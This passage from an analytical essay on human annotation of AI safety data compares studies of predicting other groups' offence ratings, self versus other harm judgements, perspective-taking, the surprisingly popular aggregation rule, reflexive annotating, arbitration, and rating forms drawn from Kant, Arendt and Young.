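On general comments, trying to predict another group's reactions barely helped. Compared with using people's own reactions, it changed accuracy by at most 0.04 in either direction. On abortion, all six sets of predictions were less accurate than the predictors' own reactions. Four of the drops were 0.10 or less, but the two between independents and Republicans were large. The two groups' own reactions agreed at 0.36, but independents' predictions of Republicans' reactions scored only 0.15, and Republicans' predictions of independents' reactions scored 0.18.

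The predictors often agreed with one another even when they were wrong. On general comments, Democrats and independents agreed at 0.49 about what Republicans would find offensive, higher than any accuracy figure in the table. On abortion, Republicans and independents agreed at 0.57 about what would offend Democrats, yet neither group's predictions were better than chance. A developer who judged the ratings by inter-rater agreement would have trusted these abortion predictions most. Weerasooriya and colleagues warn that moderators in a pool without Republicans could agree about what offends Republicans without reflecting what Republicans think.

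The two papers disagree about which group predicts worst. Weerasooriya and colleagues name Republicans, who were worse than independents at predicting Democrats and worse than Democrats at predicting independents. Pandita and colleagues find that independents predicted both parties best and that Democrats were the most isolated. The choice of comments probably explains the difference, because the ranking seems to depend on the subject. The 2023 ranking comes from the general comments, but on abortion Republicans predicted independents much better than Democrats did. When the 2023 kappas are averaged over all three sets of comments, weighted by size, Republicans score 0.23 at predicting independents and Democrats score 0.19.

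The comments about guns add little evidence. Every kappa for them was close to zero, including those between the groups' own reactions. Kappa can be that low when almost every comment gets the same label or when the ratings are mostly noise, so the groups did not necessarily misunderstand one another.

Noise also makes the other accuracy figures look worse than they are. Predictors had to match the majority of perhaps six or seven Republicans, and a second panel of Republicans wouldn't have matched that majority perfectly either. Pandita and colleagues report an alpha of only 0.139 among individual Republicans, compared with 0.176 among Democrats and 0.208 among independents. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average ratings of two panels of six Republicans would correlate at about 0.49, and those of two such panels of independents at about 0.61. These correlations are only roughly comparable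 with kappa, but Weerasooriya and colleagues' conclusion that Republicans are the "least understood" group may partly reflect how much Republicans disagreed among themselves.

Pandita and colleagues suggest that a developer with a small budget could recruit slightly more independents, because they can approximate the views of both parties. The evidence for this is thin. At an alpha of 0.35, most of the disagreement remains, and on general comments, independents' own reactions matched Republicans' reactions better than their predictions did. Pandita and colleagues also warn against relying on independents when comments may contain coded insults that most people miss. Such insults are among the harms that a varied panel is most useful for catching.

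### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Many rating forms ask about other people without naming a group. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Just a strange pic* with the 637 raters of the DIVE image project. Raters scored each image from 0 to 4 on how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it.

| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
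| Latine | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |

Every group thought the images would harm others more than themselves. The five ethnic groups, which were of similar size by design, rated harm to themselves at about 0.87 on average but predicted about 1.17 for others. If "others" means the rest of the panel, the average prediction was about a third too high. But Wang and colleagues point out that the question let each rater decide who the others were. A rater who was thinking of children or trauma survivors may have been right to give a higher score. One rater commented that an image could be traumatic for women who had experienced sexual harassment at work.

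Asking raters about harm to others also hides differences between groups. Average scores for harm to self differ by as much as 0.39 between ethnic groups, but scores for harm to others differ by only 0.20. Between men and women, the difference shrinks from 0.21 to 0.08. A developer who asks only whether "people" would find an output harmful will learn less about which groups object to it.

Women had a significantly smaller gap between the two scores than men, and White raters had a significantly larger gap than everyone else. Much of the difference between White raters and the rest comes from Black raters, since the other three groups' gaps average 0.32, almost the same as White raters' 0.34. Women and Black raters might have smaller gaps because many of the images showed people like them, so images that harmed others also harmed them. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing 350 sexual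 or gender-related images from the comparison of women with men, and 200 images about race or nationality from the comparison of White raters with the rest. Both differences stayed nearly the same, so those images don't explain them.

The paper contradicts itself about which question produced more agreement. Its text says that raters scored harm to themselves more consistently than harm to others, but the CrowdTruth agreement scores are 0.568 for harm to self and 0.658 for harm to others. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018) defines this score as the overall agreement among raters on an item, and *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) confirms that an evenly split item scores low. Unless the researchers swapped the two numbers, raters agreed more about other people's reactions than about their own.

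That would fit the political study, in which predictors often shared the same mistaken view of a group. Wang and colleagues suggest that people can be surer of their own reactions, but they can be sure of a reaction that others don't share. Raters' agreement that an output would harm other people is therefore weak evidence that it would.

One image shows how wrong such a judgement can be. Its prompt included a slur against Black people, and all the non-Black raters labelled the image unsafe, while all the Black raters labelled it safe. A majority vote would have labelled it unsafe, as would a panel that excluded Black raters to spare them the burden. However, only about six Black raters would have seen the image. Wang and colleagues also picked it from 1,000 images as an exception, since Black raters scored harm to themselves higher than any other group did.

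The two sides may also have judged different things. The researchers told raters to focus on the image, but comments on other items show that some people judged the prompt as well. A non-Black rater may have reacted to the slur in the prompt while a Black rater looked at a harmless picture. To settle this, a developer would have to ask the Black raters why they passed the image, rather than ask the non-Black raters to imagine the Black raters' reactions more carefully.

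### Whether imagining another person improves accuracy

Eyal, Steffel and Epley, in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), tested more directly the advice to put oneself in someone else's shoes. In 25 experiments, they gave some participants this instruction and had others do the same task without it. The tasks included reading emotions from faces and postures, telling fake smiles from real ones, spotting lies, and predicting a spouse's preferences.

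In a survey of 336 people who each read about one of eight such tasks, 68% predicted that instructing participants to take the other person's perspective would make them more accurate. The experiments found no consistent improvement, and accuracy was slightly worse overall. Participants who took the other person's perspective put in more effort and were sometimes more confident. They also relied less on their own point of view, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate.

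Eyal and colleagues argue that earlier research often confused relying less on one's own view with understanding someone else's. Suppose a rater predicts another group's verdicts by taking her own answers and reversing a random 30% of them, because she has been told that other people see things differently. If the two groups disagree on 80% of the items, her accuracy rises from 20% to 38%. If they agree on 80%, it falls from 80% to 62%. She knows nothing about the other group in either case. A researcher who studied only issues that divide the groups would conclude that imagining the other group's view had helped her understand it.

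This may have happened when independents and Republicans predicted each other's reactions to comments about abortion. The two groups reacted more alike than either seems to have expected, so moving away from their own reactions made their predictions worse.

In the final experiment, people became more accurate when they learned the other person's view through conversation, but not when they only imagined it. *Through a looking glass darkly* draws on a wider body of research to suggest that perspective-taking is likely to improve accuracy only in very specific circumstances, and that finding out someone's perspective directly is the most widely effective method.

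These results are evidence against rating forms that ask people to guess how others feel, although the experiments concerned individuals and everyday judgements, not groups and harmful content. They are weaker evidence against Arendt, because participants were told to imagine being the other person, which is the empathy she rejected, and were scored on matching that person's thoughts, which was never her aim.

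### Using predictions to overrule a majority

Predictions about other people can be useful even when they are inaccurate. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. Its "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. If 40% of raters call a reply harmful and the average prediction was 25%, the rule picks "harmful", even though 60% of raters called the reply acceptable.

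Suppose the reply gives a drug dose in an unfamiliar unit. If the dose is dangerous, 40% of raters will notice and call the reply harmful. If the dose is safe, 15% will call it harmful by mistake. The majority will say "acceptable" in both cases, so a majority vote can't detect a dangerous dose. Suppose also that the raters know these percentages and initially think a reply like this has a 35% chance of being dangerous.

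1. A rater who notices a problem raises that chance to 59%. She therefore expects about 30% of raters to say "harmful", a figure between 15% and 40%.
2. A rater who notices nothing lowers the chance to 28% and expects about 22% to say "harmful".
3. If the dose is dangerous, 40% of the panel makes the first prediction and 60% makes the second. The average prediction is 25%, and the actual share is 40%, so "harmful" is surprisingly popular.
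4. If the dose is safe, the average prediction is about 23% and the actual share is 15%. "Acceptable" is then surprisingly popular.

The rule works because raters are unsure whether the dose is dangerous, so their predictions fall between the two possible shares. The actual share is therefore above the average prediction if the dose is dangerous and below it if the dose is safe.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction ranged from 14% on general knowledge to 48% on capitals.

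The artworks are the closest parallel to rare harms. Art professionals knew that most works are cheap, so they tended to guess low. The average professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule reduced the share of votes needed to classify a work as high-priced from 50% to about 25%. Raters who know that most chatbot replies are safe may be similarly reluctant to call one harmful.

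The rule needs one true answer because the argument compares what people would say if the dose were dangerous with what they would say if it were safe. There may be no such answer for a joke that offends 40% of a population. If raters expected it to offend only 25%, the developer learns that they misjudged one another, but not that the 40% are right and the 60% are wrong. A developer whose standard is public opinion should simply record the 40%.

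Prelec and colleagues claim the rule can also be used for other questions, including judgements of artistic merit and legal disputes. Their tests don't support this, since the artworks had market prices and every other question had a factual answer. The Bayesian truth serum, a related method, rewards people for answers that are more common than predicted. Pandita and colleagues say it works less well for subjective social media posts because it assumes a single truth.

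The rule could also make mistakes if raters overestimate other people's sensitivity, as those in the image study may have. If 55% of raters call a reply harmful but raters predicted on average that 65% would, the rule returns "acceptable" despite the majority's objections. Raters could exploit the rule by entering a low prediction for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the truth serum's rewards to discourage this.

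### Asking raters about their own position

Raters can also examine where their own judgement comes from before thinking about anyone else's. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) call this "reflexive annotating" in *Label from Somewhere*. They recruited 30 people through Prolific to judge whether two short advertisements, one for a secretary and one for a beauty product, were fair.

Raters first listed their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how each had affected their lives. They scored each text for fairness, then reread it, highlighted the passages that had influenced them, and attached parts of their identity to each passage. They could choose several parts, add their own, and explain the connection. The parts they chose varied with the text. One Black woman linked her judgement of the job advertisement to gender and her judgement of the beauty advertisement to ethnicity,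 which a fixed demographic profile wouldn't have shown.

Some raters noticed limits to their own view. One admitted that she had no first-hand understanding of disability and tended to overlook disabled people's needs. Another had called the job advertisement "very fair", but on rereading it realised that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual people. Others imagined situations they had never faced. A man who had never experienced discrimination in hiring said he could "easily" put himself in the place of someone who had, a kind of confidence that Young distrusts.

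The explanations weren't always reliable. One rater wrote that people on low incomes might feel excluded by a luxury product, but tagged the passage only with her gender. A model trained on the tags wouldn't learn that she was objecting to exclusion by class. The form could also have created some of the links it recorded between identity and judgements, since a rater who has to say how her identity shaped a judgement will probably find something to write. Arzberger and colleagues had no comparison group that reread the texts without reflecting on identity, so rereading alone may have led people to change their minds. They designed the texts to contain obvious cues about fairness and didn't check the judgements against any outside standard.

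The method is also slow. Participants took 32 minutes on average to judge two texts, which at £9 an hour costs about £2.40 per text. Weerasooriya and colleagues paid $0.10 per comment, including the predictions. A developer could buy 20 or more ordinary ratings for the price of one reflexive rating.

Such reflections can also be hard on raters. In the five follow-up interviews, one man described returning to painful childhood memories, and a White woman described feeling guilty about her advantages. Some participants wrote only a word or two, or something unrelated. Arzberger and colleagues interpret this as a choice to withdraw from a demanding task, though these participants could also have been careless. A developer who wants such reflections should make them optional and probably save them for borderline items, where an explanation would be most useful.

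### Discussing and arbitrating disagreements

Conversation gives raters information that they couldn't have imagined. Suppose one member of an 11-person panel recognises a coded insult in a reply. Without discussion, she loses the vote 10 to 1. If the raters talk first, she can explain the phrase, and she needs to persuade only five of the other ten for a majority. If each has an independent 60% chance of changing their mind, she wins 83% of the time.

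But she would do just as well with an equally persuasive false explanation. If only 30% of listeners accept a false explanation, it wins 15% of the time. Discussion therefore improves verdicts to the extent that raters can tell good reasons from bad ones. It is most promising for facts that a listener can check, such as the history of a phrase, and riskier when a confident speaker is only reporting a strong feeling. Raters who talk are also no longer independent, so a unanimous vote after discussion is weaker evidence than the same vote from raters who never spoke to each other.

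A developer can record each rater's answer before and after the discussion to keep evidence of both how opinion divided and which reasons changed it. The GuardTrace-VL specialists discussed ambiguous sample items until they agreed, and recording their initial answers as well would have given more information than the final consensus alone. Discussion does not always produce agreement. The three psychiatrists who rated mental-health replies discussed the scales for 90 minutes beforehand and still applied them differently.

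Arbitration replaces the group conversation with a reviewer who reads both sides. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 protocol by Weidinger and colleagues, in which raters gave graded scores with written justifications and arbitrators reviewed disagreements to set the final labels. Wang and colleagues value this approach because it brings out the raters' reasoning, which is ignored in most safety tasks.

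Arbitration is an efficient way to get facts right. If two raters are each right 80% of the time, independently, they will agree on 68% of items, and an arbitrator will decide the other 32%. If the arbitrator is also right 80% of the time, 89.6% of the final labels will be correct. A majority vote of three such raters would be equally accurate, but it would take three judgements per item instead of 2.32 on average. If reading the justifications raises the arbitrator's accuracy to 90%, 92.8% of the final labels will be correct.

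On questions of value, the same efficiency gives the arbitrator a great deal of power. If 60% of people would call an item harmful, two random raters will disagree about it 48% of the time. One person who arbitrates every dispute will therefore decide almost half of items this divisive by their own values. Rotating arbitrators would spread that power, and publishing their reasons would make their decisions easier to challenge. The developer should still keep the original ratings.

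### Three rating forms

The philosophies of Kant, Arendt and Young suggest different rating forms. The forms described here are inferences from their work, and neither the philosophers nor the rating studies propose them. Arzberger and colleagues, for example, base their method on feminist theories of knowledge and a tool called the Social Identity Map. Suppose the item being rated is a chatbot's joke about deafness.

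A rating form in Kant's spirit would hide other raters' answers. The rater would judge the joke, then say whether anything peculiar to her, such as a bad mood or a memory of a particular person, had influenced her judgement. She would set that influence aside and judge again. Reflexive annotating starts in a similar way, but Arzberger and colleagues want to preserve the influence of a rater's position, whereas Kant wants her to discount it. She wouldn't have to predict others' votes, because Kant's approach relies on possible judgements rather than actual ones. The instructions would have to distinguish a passing mood from relevant knowledge, or a deaf rater might discount experience that helps her recognise the harm.

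Arendt's version would ask the rater to choose several positions, such as those of a deaf employee and a deaf comedian, and say what she herself would think of the joke in each. She would then give a single verdict and explain how she had dealt with any conflict between the positions. In vicarious rating, by contrast, the rater tries to report what deaf people think. The form would also record which positions she had considered, so the developer could see gaps that the panel's verdict alone wouldn't reveal, such as none of 50 raters having thought of a deaf person.

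Young would object to any request that a hearing rater judge from a deaf employee's position. On her form, raters would first say what they don't know and whose account they would need to hear. They could answer "I can't judge this without more information", and the developer would then give them comments from deaf people or send the item to deaf raters. For the image with the slur, the developer would have had to ask Black raters for their reasons before accepting the other raters' unanimous verdict. The results from Eyal and colleagues favour this form when the aim is to learn how a group reacts, because people became more accurate by getting information from the other person.

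A developer could compare the forms by randomly assigning each rater to one of them, to a plain form, or to a form that includes written accounts from deaf people. If the aim is to predict deaf people's reactions, the developer can compare each group's verdicts with ratings from a separate panel of deaf raters. That test would be fair to Young's form but not to Kant's or Arendt's, since neither of them thought a good judgement had to match the opinions of the people it considered. For their forms, the developer could check whether verdicts depend less on raters' own circumstances, for instance whether hearing and deaf raters agree more. Raters might agree more because they share a stereotype, so the developer would also need to read their reasons.
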